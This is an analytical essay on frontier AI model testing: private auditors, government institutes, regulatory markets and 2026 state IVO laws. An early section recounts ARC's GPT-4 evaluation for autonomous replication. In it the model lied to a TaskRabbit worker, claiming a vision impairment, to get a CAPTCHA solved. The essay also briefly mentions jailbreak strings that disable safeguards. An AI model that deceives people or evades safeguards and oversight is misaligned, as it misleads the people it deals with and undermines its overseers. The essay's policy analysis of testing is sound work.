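# Who should test frontier language models: licensed private auditors, government bodies or outside researchers

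## The question of who should test frontier models, and how it arose

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability for its time. One example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 gained its abilities through training on a very large amount of text, rather than from OpenAI programming them one by one. Nobody, including OpenAI, could know in advance what the finished model would be able to do, so someone had to test it to find out.

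In 2022 and 2023, as language models came into wide use, people began to disagree about who should test frontier models. Developers already tested their own, and few people thought they should stop. The dispute was over who else should test them, and with what powers. The three main candidates were state-licensed private auditors, government testing bodies, and researchers at universities and civil-society groups whom the developer neither hires nor directs.

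### What testing involves

Testing can mean evaluation, red-teaming or auditing. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. To evaluate a dangerous ability, testers choose the ability (say, finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit), write tasks that require it, run the model on them and score the results, ideally against a baseline such as a person with a search engine. Red-teaming is less structured. Testers act as attackers and probe for whatever goes wrong, changing their approach as they learn. In an audit, auditors judge a model or a company against a stated standard or claim. They may use evaluations as evidence, but they also examine things they can't learn by prompting the model. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, includes among its questions for auditors whether someone with real power inside the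 company, but no direct part in building the system, reviewed it.

The outside testing of GPT-4 included the first two activities. OpenAI described it in a system card, a document on a model's risks and safeguards, attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). From August 2022, the company recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from biological risk to law, to probe early versions of the model. Some put the same questions about unconventional weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found the research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours. Security specialists under contract to OpenAI found the model poor at turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI conceded that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of experts had probably influenced what they probed.

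The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, ran the most elaborate of these tests. It wanted to know whether GPT-4, running as a program on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it execute code, reason step by step in text and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested it on component tasks, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person or installing a language model on a new server. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

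ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, but it could not fine-tune them (train them further on the task), which might have changed the result. It also did not have the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weakness in these areas had partly held the earlier versions back. When OpenAI released the model, it wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

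The team behind the test has since renamed itself METR and kept measuring the same ability. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called it "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means acquiring resources, creating copies and coping with new obstacles in the wild.

### Kinds of audit, degrees of access

ARC's work was an evaluation rather than an audit proper, and it produced a finding about ability without a pass or fail. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional division of audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, such as a public authority buying a facial-recognition system, does the check or hires someone to do it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes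 on the specific task of auditing, usually against an existing standard. The auditors in this broad category include the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), when its regulators check a medical AI tool before it goes on the market.

Raji and colleagues therefore also distinguished internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the company, from external oversight, by people without one. A consultant whom a developer pays may count as a third party without being external. Journalists and academics who expose a system's faults are external, but by convention their work is not called an audit. These distinctions matter for understanding the 2023 debate because many people called for "independent" or "third-party" checks, which could mean checks by a hired accountancy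 firm or by a government inspector.

What testers can find depends partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send queries and read the answers, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals or related records, such as notes on how the developer trained it. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. ARC had close to black-box access to GPT-4, although this included several unreleased versions.

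A tester can have a licence, an accreditation, a contract or all three. A licence is permission from the state for an activity that is otherwise unlawful, and the state can withdraw it. An accreditation is a recognised body's finding that an auditor is competent at a certain kind of work, and an auditor can practise without one unless the law requires it. A contract between developer and tester settles practical matters such as the fee, the access and who may publish what. Most people who called for licensing in 2023 meant licences for developers to build or release a model, whereas a licensed private auditor holds a licence to test.

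### The three answers

Under private auditing, the state decides who may audit, and firms or non-profits carry out the audits. In the most developed version, called a regulatory market, the state sets required outcomes and developers must buy oversight from competing licensed regulators. This approach is appealing because private organisations can pay for scarce specialists and grow with demand. Its obvious weakness is that developers hire the organisations that check them.

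One option is for the state to employ the testers. Britain and the United States both set up institutes to do this, beginning in late 2023. Such an institute does not depend on fees from the companies it examines, and it may be able to use secret information, for instance about weapons, that a government would hesitate to share with a private firm. However, politicians control its budget, and it has to compete with the developers for staff.

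Outside researchers, the third candidate, choose their own questions and usually publish what they find. Raji and colleagues argued in 2022, before the release of GPT-4, that policy on algorithms gave them too small a role. Their independence also means that they have no right to see anything beyond the public product, and nobody can order them to examine a dull but important model.

### What people asked for in 2023

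On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for a few concrete reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He then proposed safety standards and tests that a model would have to pass before release, including tests of whether it could replicate itself and escape. He also asked for independent audits, "not just from the company or the agency", by experts who could say whether a model met the thresholds. Later accounts tend to compress these proposals. Fortune (2025), for example, recalled a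 proposal for a federal agency "responsible for licensing and auditing AI models."

So Altman kept at least part of the auditing outside the agency that would grant the licence. He didn't say who would employ or pay these experts. Earlier in the hearing, when Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested independent testing laboratories, Altman had welcomed findings from "independent agencies or companies", which could include both government and private testers. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, rather than for what models could do at the time. He wanted the threshold set high enough to spare small companies and open-source projects. It could be an amount of computing power or, as he preferred, abilities such as helping to create novel biological agents.

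He testified that before any release OpenAI engages outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". But the GPT-4 system card describes red-teaming by people whom OpenAI selected and a preliminary evaluation of versions that it did not release. Neither is an audit as Raji and colleagues define the term.

Marcus wanted a larger role for scientists, with access to systems before wide release and close work with governments "to hold the company's feet to the fire". He recommended to Kennedy a safety review like the FDA's, a nimble monitoring agency with authority to recall products, and money for research on AI safety. He told Hirono that a developer should have to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and that scientifically qualified external reviewers should judge it. Montgomery disagreed with both men about the agency. She preferred rules for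 particular high-risk uses, with existing regulators in charge and companies assessing the impact of their own systems.

Altman later changed his position. He appeared before the Senate again in May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," Fortune reported.

Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2023 hearing, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a framework for legislation on 7 September 2023 (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents). The text from Blumenthal's office is that year's clearest statement of the view that the state should lead. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data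 governance and incident reporting. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would bind the body's staff, to limit capture and the movement of staff between regulator and industry. Developers would also have to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate a model's performance, but the framework does not mention private auditors.

Under this plan, a developer would need a testing programme to get a licence, and the oversight body could audit the developer, but the plan does not settle whether the body's own staff would ever run dangerous-capability tests. At a hearing the following week, Blumenthal described the framework as a blueprint for legislation, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. A later bill by the same two senators, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, went further on this point.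 According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, it would make developers submit advanced systems for tests of weaponisation and loss of control before deployment, and would have the Department of Energy produce data to guide federal oversight.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) holds the broadest record of opinion from 2023. In April, NTIA (2023) asked the public which measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are lawful, safe and otherwise trustworthy. By mid-June it had received roughly 1,447 written comments. These need to be read with some care, because the request covered AI of every kind and a number of the objections to audits came from people thinking of recruitment software or health insurance.

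Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) that there was no robust and comprehensive process for evaluating advanced AI, and offered to help build an auditing framework that government agencies could put into practice. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) lists Anthropic among those who wanted mandatory adversarial testing before release, either through NIST, the US standards agency, or through access for researchers. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to afford this work, and in a memo on the 2024 budget it recommended a $15 million increase for NIST's work on AI.

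The accountancy firm PwC proposed a milder rule to NTIA, under which companies would disclose third-party assurance or explain that no accountability work had taken place. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of public companies, called for standards first, then discussed possibly requiring independent third-party assurance that companies comply with them (CAQ, 2023). PwC and the Center's members sell assurance, so they could profit from such requirements. Consumer Reports (2023), which does not sell assurance, also asked for rigorous third-party testing of high-risk AI, but on condition that regulators and courts backed it and the results were public.

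AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, opposed relying mainly on audits. It set out this view in a framework it wrote with the groups Accountable Tech and EPIC in August 2023. The deadline for comments had passed, but NTIA quoted the framework alongside the comments it received. The three groups argued that schemes relying primarily on audits "tend to further empower industry leaders" and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They objected most strongly to audits by the company itself or its contractors. Their argument is against using audits as a substitute for a regulator, and it does little to weaken the case for government testing.

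NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, supported compulsory third-party audits of frontier models and their developers' governance, before and after deployment. ARC thought it could be important to require the measurement of dangerous capabilities in models much more capable than existing ones. Business groups mostly resisted compulsory audits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) expressed "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit, citing the shortage of standards and practitioners. NTIA counted OpenAI among the supporters of voluntary commitments on pre-deployment testing. This may be consistent with Altman's testimony a month before, despite looking like a retreat from it, because he had reserved licensing for future systems.

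### A dispute about who should lead

Few of these people wanted only one kind of tester. Altman asked for an agency and independent experts, Marcus for an agency and scientists, and Blumenthal and Hawley for an oversight body with a right of access for researchers. Princeton CITP (2023), a group of technology-policy researchers, told NTIA that accountability should have "multiple, overlapping mechanisms". Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* called for researchers, laboratories, regulators and auditors to work together. In 2024, NTIA favored a mix of internal and independent evaluations, and thought that the riskiest systems might need independent ones. The remaining dispute was largely about who should lead: who sets the thresholds, who decides how much a tester may see, and whose finding can hold up a release.

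Five criteria bear on the choice of tester, and arguments about each had begun to emerge in 2023. One is expertise, or whether a tester has people who can find a dangerous ability that the developer missed. When asked after the hearing whether everyone who understood these systems already worked for a company, Marcus told TechCrunch that finding enough auditors, and giving them an incentive to do the work, was "a real worry", though he thought the supply of computer scientists was large. Another is scale, because even an expert tester may not get to every important model and new version in time. ARC, for example, never tested the version of GPT-4 that the public used.

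Another issue is how much an audit costs and who pays for it. The Chamber of Commerce put the price at "hundreds of thousands of dollars"; a group of certification specialists replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing a system. The specialists are surely right about frontier developers, though the Chamber may be right about small firms.

Capture means a tester comes to serve those it tests, or those who control it, instead of the public. One commenter warned NTIA that market incentives probably favour lax audits. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework show that the senators saw a similar danger for officials. Secrecy concerns what testers may see and publish. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy tools, suggested that auditors could run specific queries on a company's data without obtaining it. BSA, the software industry's association, feared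 that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish their internal assessments.

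## How a market of licensed private auditors would work

The leading design for private auditing is the regulatory market. Clark and Hadfield (2020) described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a preprint dated December 2019 that used commercial drones as its main example. Hadfield and Clark (2023) restated the proposal that April in *Regulatory Markets*. The fullest version, also titled *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), appeared in the law journal *Jurimetrics* and covers the testing of frontier models.

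Both authors have had ties to companies that the scheme would regulate. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, listed OpenAI among her affiliations in 2019 and 2023, though by 2026 she listed only Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. These ties are somewhat relevant because developers would probably rather choose their regulator than have the government assign one. But the scheme would also make Anthropic and OpenAI pay for checks that US federal law did not require of them in 2023.

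### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark think that existing AI rules have a "technical deficit", meaning that they don't specify in operational terms how a system must behave. They contrast this with Canada's rules for toys. A soft toy fails if a sample of its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Any manufacturer can run that test. The EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework, however, call for developers to identify, assess and reduce risks without specifying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

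Governments have mostly hoped that standards bodies would supply the detail, which Hadfield and Clark call a false hope. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, a company writes an AI policy, assesses impacts, keeps records and sets itself objectives such as fairness, but it still decides for itself what counts as fair.

China has gone further, with a technical standard that requires developers of generative AI to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. So a state can write numerical requirements for language models, although Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how these affect the systems' quality and cost. Refusals are also easy to count, but they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of the same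 model.

The other fault is a "democratic deficit", in which private people who answer to no electorate make political choices. Hadfield and Clark don't object to all private standards. They accept the steam boiler safety standards that the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote in 1836, because everyone wanted to prevent riverboat explosions. Discrimination is different because societies normally settle what counts as discrimination through legislation, judges and juries, yet the international standards body ISO has published statistical measures of bias in AI. Most of the experts on ISO's committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public also has to buy the standards, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them.

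They make the same complaint about developers' own red-teaming, because company managers decide when a model is safe enough. Biological weapons differ from the boiler case, even though hardly anyone wants terrorists to have them, because a model that refuses every question about viruses is useless to a vaccine researcher. How much risk to accept to keep a model useful is a political question.

### How the market would run

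The government first sets the outcomes it wants but leaves open how to reach them. The outcomes can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety.

Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, then apply for licences by showing that their methods would achieve the required outcomes. The government licenses several in each field so that they compete. The law requires every company in the field to hire and pay one of them, but the company chooses which one and can switch.

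The private regulator can then write rules, inspect and impose fines, as a government agency would. Hadfield and Clark also want it to invent "regulatory technology". For example, a regulator of banks might build software that continually samples their transactions, and a regulator of self-driving cars might have the power to modify the cars' algorithms.

The government measures each regulator's results. It could compare accident rates among the cars each one oversees, or check random samples of transactions for money laundering. If a regulator does badly, the government can attach conditions to its licence, or suspend or revoke the licence.

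A regulatory market differs from self-regulation because the government decides what the rules must achieve. In ordinary performance-based regulation, the regulated company works out its own methods, whereas in a regulatory market an independent firm works them out and makes money if they are good and cheap. Hadfield and Clark hope that this will draw engineers and venture capital into regulation. *What are regulatory markets?* (2020), a summary from the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, which Hadfield then directed, quotes their hope for a "start-up dynamic". They doubt, without offering much evidence, that government engineers could do the same: "This is just not what the public sector is good at."

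A private regulator in this sense writes the detailed requirements and enforces them, whereas an auditor applies someone else's standard and leaves others to act on the result. The regulator's authority comes partly from its contract with the company and partly from the state.

Recent laws and bills mostly use the term "independent verification organisations", or IVOs, which are closer to auditors than to private regulators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that an IVO should check whether a system meets specified requirements and should not decide which risks call for regulation. If a private regulator is careless, it may give all its clients a bad standard to follow, whereas a careless auditor misjudges one company against a sound standard.

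### The example of biological weapons

Hadfield and Clark discuss, as an example, firms that would red-team frontier models to see whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some likely applicants already exist. Hadfield and Clark mention METR and Apollo Research, which both test models for developers, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which Anthropic hired in 2023 to study how its models might speed up work on such weapons.

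The government would first announce when it expected to license red-teaming firms, and set a date by which every frontier developer, including those that release their models' weights to the public, must have a paid contract with one. It would then set up an expert group to judge licence applicants. Because the science is young, Hadfield and Clark would have the group at first apply a general principle rather than numerical criteria. Roughly, a firm's testing should warrant "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not make non-state actors any better at producing toxins on an official US list of bioterror agents.

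The expert group would decide what each part of this means. The test compares what such people could do with the model and without it, so a model that repeats a textbook does not necessarily fail. "State-of-the-art" means the firm must keep up with new attacks, such as strings of apparently meaningless characters that switch off a model's safeguards. "High confidence" describes the testing rather than the model. If a firm tried a few hundred obvious prompts and found nothing, the group could reasonably decide that this proved very little and refuse the licence.

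The group would give applicants early guidance, decide which of the first batch to license, and then re-examine the licensed firms, quite often at first. Over time it would add more specific requirements or metrics. Hadfield and Clark expect that non-profit testers would either attract philanthropic money on the scale that OpenAI did when it began, or become start-ups.

The example gives much more detail on how a firm gets a licence than on what the firm may do when a model fails. In the general scheme, a private regulator can impose requirements and fines, so presumably it could demand stronger safeguards. It is less clear whether the regulator could stop a release, and developers would surely care about that more than anything else in the contract.

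### Does the argument hold?

The case for a regulatory market depends on at least four premises:

1. The government can state the outcome it wants and measure whether each private regulator achieves it.
2. Private regulators compete on price and convenience, and not on leniency.
3. A private regulator that does poor work will probably lose its licence.
4. There are enough developers to support several competing regulators.

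#### Measuring outcomes

The premise that regulators' results can be measured is plausible for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to count. If the cars one regulator oversees crash twice as often as its rivals', the difference will soon be visible. Regulators of frontier models are much harder to compare by the number of catastrophes, because everyone hopes there will be none.

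Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year under a careful private regulator and 1% a year under a careless one. Over ten years, the careful regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 90% chance. A decade without a disaster therefore gives the government almost no evidence about which kind it has licensed. If the government started with even odds and relied only on clean records, it would need about 330 years to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the regulator was careful, while developers release new models every few months.

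The government therefore has to measure something else. It could rely on a body like the expert group in the biological-weapons example, which judges the quality of the testing instead of waiting for an attack. It could also check the auditors' work directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest that, for drones, a government might try to break into systems that a private regulator had approved. A similar check should work for language models. The expert group could give each licensed firm a model with a weakness the group already knew about, and see which firms found it. The government could also count smaller incidents, such as when a user got dangerous instructions but did no harm with them.

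I think the planted weakness is the best of these, because it gives a score that a firm can't talk its way around.

It still covers only the weaknesses that the expert group knows how to plant, so a firm could find all of them and still miss a new kind of attack.

Models also change. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting tested, and that an updated model needs a fresh review. They also note that US states and the federal government have not yet settled on common criteria for IVOs to apply. So the measurement premise holds only in a weaker form. A government can measure how well a firm finds known kinds of danger, but not how much safer the firm has made the world. Even that requires people who understand the tests, and Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still have to recruit more technical experts.

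#### Competing on price

In Hadfield and Clark's account, the licence sets a quality standard that all private regulators have to meet, so they compete for developers' business on cost and efficiency. This works only if the government can tell when a regulator has fallen below the standard. If it can't, the cheapest way for a regulator to win clients is to examine developers less thoroughly.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. Regulators choose between expensive, high-quality evaluation and cheap evaluation that detects nothing. AI companies see which kind of regulator they have, then decide whether to develop safely. Without government help, regulators choose the cheap evaluation. Paying every regulator the same amount doesn't change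 this if the government can't tell good regulators from bad ones.

Bova and colleagues then compared two other payments. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The bounty works badly, as a simplified version of the game shows. In this version, good evaluation costs a regulator 1 unit per client, poor evaluation costs nothing, and companies behave safely only when their regulator is good. Under the bounty, a good regulator's clients all behave safely, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1 unit per client. A poor regulator catches nobody either, but it breaks even because it spent nothing on evaluation. Regulators therefore drift towards poor evaluation, and companies stop behaving safely.

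Under a vigilant payment of *g*, the good regulator earns *g* − 1, where 1 is the cost of good evaluation. The poor regulator misses unsafe behaviour and forfeits the payment if the government discovers the miss. If the government discovers every miss, the good regulator earns more whenever *g* is greater than 1. If it discovers only a fraction *q* of them, the poor regulator keeps (1 − *q*)*g* on average, and the good regulator earns more only when *g* is greater than 1/*q*. For example, if the government discovers one miss in ten, the payment has to be more than ten times the cost of good evaluation.

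The threat of losing a licence works much like the vigilant payment, since a private regulator keeps its fees unless the government catches it failing. The premise about price therefore depends on the premise about measurement, and it is weakest for rare catastrophes, where most of the regulator's misses are never discovered.

Bova and colleagues were still fairly optimistic. In their model, a regulatory market was better than direct government regulation at reducing risk without slowing harmless projects, provided the government stayed vigilant. However, the companies in the model mostly react to the regulator they have, rather than shopping around for a lenient one as real developers could. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the legal research group LawAI, objects to such proposals because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.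 LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital when they judged a developer's safety.

#### Losing a licence

Hadfield and Clark give two examples of governments that relied on private checks and failed to supervise them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and the regulator's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported. The 2019 preprint also drew more hopeful lessons from private certifiers of medical devices and from the approved bodies that regulate lawyers in the UK.

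Neither system had the kind of supervision that Hadfield and Clark want, so the two failures don't prove that a regulatory market would fail. But they suggest that governments find it easy to delegate a job and then neglect to supervise whoever does it. Hadfield and Clark accept this. They write that their scheme can't make up for a lack of political will, and that the government would still have to pay for robust oversight even though developers' fees would cover some of the cost of regulation.

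Even a determined government might hesitate to revoke an auditor's licence, because all of that auditor's clients would need a new one. If the remaining auditors didn't have the staff to take them on, the government would have to choose between halting several developers' work and letting them continue unchecked for a while. Suspensions and licence conditions are less drastic and so easier to use, but an auditor that expects nothing worse than a condition has less to fear.

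#### Enough clients

Hadfield and Clark say that competition among private regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. They also worry that one regulator might dominate, that switching regulators might cost too much, or that regulators might collude. They suggest competition law, limits on market share and rules that make switching easier.

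These remedies seem unlikely to be enough for frontier models. If six developers were split evenly among three private regulators, a regulator that lost one client would lose half its income, so it would have a strong reason to keep both happy. A limit on market share would not help, since it could only divide the same six clients more evenly.

Supervising three private regulators instead of six developers would also save a government very little work. The saving that Hadfield and Clark point out comes from supervising five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

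A global market could partly solve the problem of too few clients. Several countries could license the same private regulator, each with its own required outcomes, and a developer could then use that one regulator to operate in many countries. This arrangement suits facial recognition, the proposal's example, better than biological weapons, where a government may not want to share what it knows with a firm that also works for other governments.

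IVOs could also find clients by serving the many organisations that use AI as well as the few that build it, as Kalkar and colleagues want them to. Some of this business already exists. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes how the Canadian telecoms company TELUS worked with Armilla AI on a third-party evaluation of its customer-service tool. But a firm that can test a customer-service chatbot for bias can't necessarily test a frontier model for knowledge of pathogens, so a large market for the first kind of test may not produce many firms that can do the second.

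It might be better to have a single private regulator than several competing ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about insurance, a different tool that would also have few customers. It recommends that one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks. With a single private regulator, developers could not switch to a more lenient one. But the regulator would also have no competitor to push it to improve, and the government would find it very hard to close it.

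### Other limits that the authors concede

Hadfield and Clark list several further risks. After a serious accident, legislators might start dictating methods as well as outcomes. If developers expected this, they would have less reason to cooperate with private regulators whose authority might not last. Adding a layer of organisations could also make regulation more complicated and opaque, and so easier to exploit. Applicants might try to get licences through corruption. Powerful companies would keep lobbying against any regulation, citing competition from China. Licensing schemes also have little control over people who download a powerful model's weights and misuse them.

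They also admit that the change may be too big to make. It would take new licensing systems, possibly new agencies, and investors willing to back an industry that hardly exists. In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute gathered 33 experts to work out what was missing. The experts concluded that governments needed clearer goals and more technical expertise, that the market needed licensing systems and insurance, and that pilot projects should come first.

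### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrowed heavily from Hadfield and Clark but made the scheme voluntary. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), and at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours market solutions. He wrote that the views in the paper were his own.

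Under his plan, a government commission licenses private bodies that show technical and legal competence and independence from industry. A developer may ask one of these bodies for certification. The body publishes safety and security standards, checks that the developer meets them and audits the developer once a year. In return, the developer is protected from certain tort lawsuits, which are claims over wrongful injury or loss. For example, if a customer misuses a certified developer's model to defraud someone, the victim can't sue the developer.

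The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped during internal testing. Ball also suggests a weaker version in which full protection would end above some threshold, such as $500 million of damage or a certain number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer might lose all protection, or courts might presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise.

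Ball justifies the protection by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. Nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster made a call. He prefers private bodies to a central regulator partly because he expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professions to press one to protect them from AI. He also doubts that Congress would fund a central regulator properly, and cites the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has lacked money despite support from both parties. He acknowledges that governments can hire good people and says that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had done so.

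Ball adds a reason for developers to avoid private regulators with a reputation for leniency. If the commission revokes a regulator's licence for negligence, all of that regulator's clients lose their legal protection at once, including those that did nothing wrong. Hadfield and Clark's scheme has no equally direct way to make a developer want a strict regulator. However, Ball himself calls the penalty blunt. The industry has so few companies that one revocation could expose a large part of it to lawsuits, so the commission might be very reluctant to revoke a licence.

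Ball's proposal also gives up much of Hadfield and Clark's remedy for the democratic deficit. They would have the government set the required outcomes from the beginning, whereas Ball would let the private bodies write the standards and give the commission no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would therefore largely decide what counts as safe enough until lawmakers add targets, such as a maximum number of incidents that cause injury or property damage. Ball says lawmakers could do this once they have more data.

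The biggest difference is that a developer can refuse to take part. It would then face the ordinary risk of lawsuits but no outside test. Ball sees this as an advantage, because the new system would have to be more attractive than the old one. But it is a serious weakness in the biological-weapons example, since the developer that most needs testing might stay out.

The reward also gives developers the least incentive to prevent the worst harms. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil pointed out in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that some harms are too large for the courts to compensate. If a model helped someone kill a million people, the damages would exceed anything the developer or a plausible insurer could pay, and after an even larger disaster there might be no working courts. Protection from lawsuits is worth less to a developer when victims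 could never collect the full damages anyway. Ball's incentive should work better for fraud and cyberattacks, where victims could realistically sue and win.

Fathom has since turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to LawAI. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a mix of the two designs, in which the government sets the outcomes, as Hadfield and Clark wanted, but developers choose whether to take part. Kalkar and colleagues report that California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 that provide for IVOs, and that California's does not require any developer to use one.

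## Laws and agreements that rely on private auditors

The American schemes of 2026 differ on whether the state must approve auditors and whether developers must hire one. Hadfield and Clark wanted both requirements. California and Connecticut chose to have the state approve auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, who doesn't need state approval. The six companies in the White House accord promised to hire an auditor, but the auditor doesn't need anyone's approval. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require only the largest developers to hire an approved auditor.

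| | California | Connecticut | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor? | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection (up to five) | Nobody | Commerce Department, for the largest developers' IVOs | Nobody |
| Who hires it? | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer | The developer | The company |
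| Must developers have one? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, but six promised to |
| What does it check? | Controls needed to comply with state law, and risks | Compliance with state AI and privacy law | Compliance with the Act | Whether safeguards are adequate | Model safety, in general terms |
| What follows from the result? | Courts may consider the audit | Verification helps the company in civil suits | The developer publishes a summary | Reports to government, and an emergency order in extreme cases | Nothing legally binding |
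| Who oversees the auditor? | The same agency | The same department | State officials can read its reports | Commerce Department, which can revoke its licence | No licensing body |

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026, ten days after the state Senate gave it final approval, 37–0. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must show their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a misleading report or a lapse in the IVO's cybersecurity.

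Developers don't have to hire an IVO to develop or operate AI in California. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements", but those requirements apply to auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

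A developer that hires an IVO gets a small benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from its model, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court hearing a negligence claim would probably consider such evidence even without this clause. The clause also covers audits that went badly, so a victim's lawyers might use a critical report against the developer that paid for it.

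The first version of the bill offered developers a much larger reward. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. Ball had suggested a similar presumption for very large harms. The private bodies could also have withdrawn a model's certificate. Legislators dropped both provisions, and later dropped a seven-member commission that would have written safety standards.

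In the market Hadfield and Clark proposed, every developer must buy oversight, so a strict private regulator can lose clients only to other regulators. Certification in California is voluntary, so developers can also choose to have no auditor. As under Ball's plan, those that most need checking may stay away. This would matter less if insurers or large customers insisted on certification, because they would treat a missing certificate as a warning.

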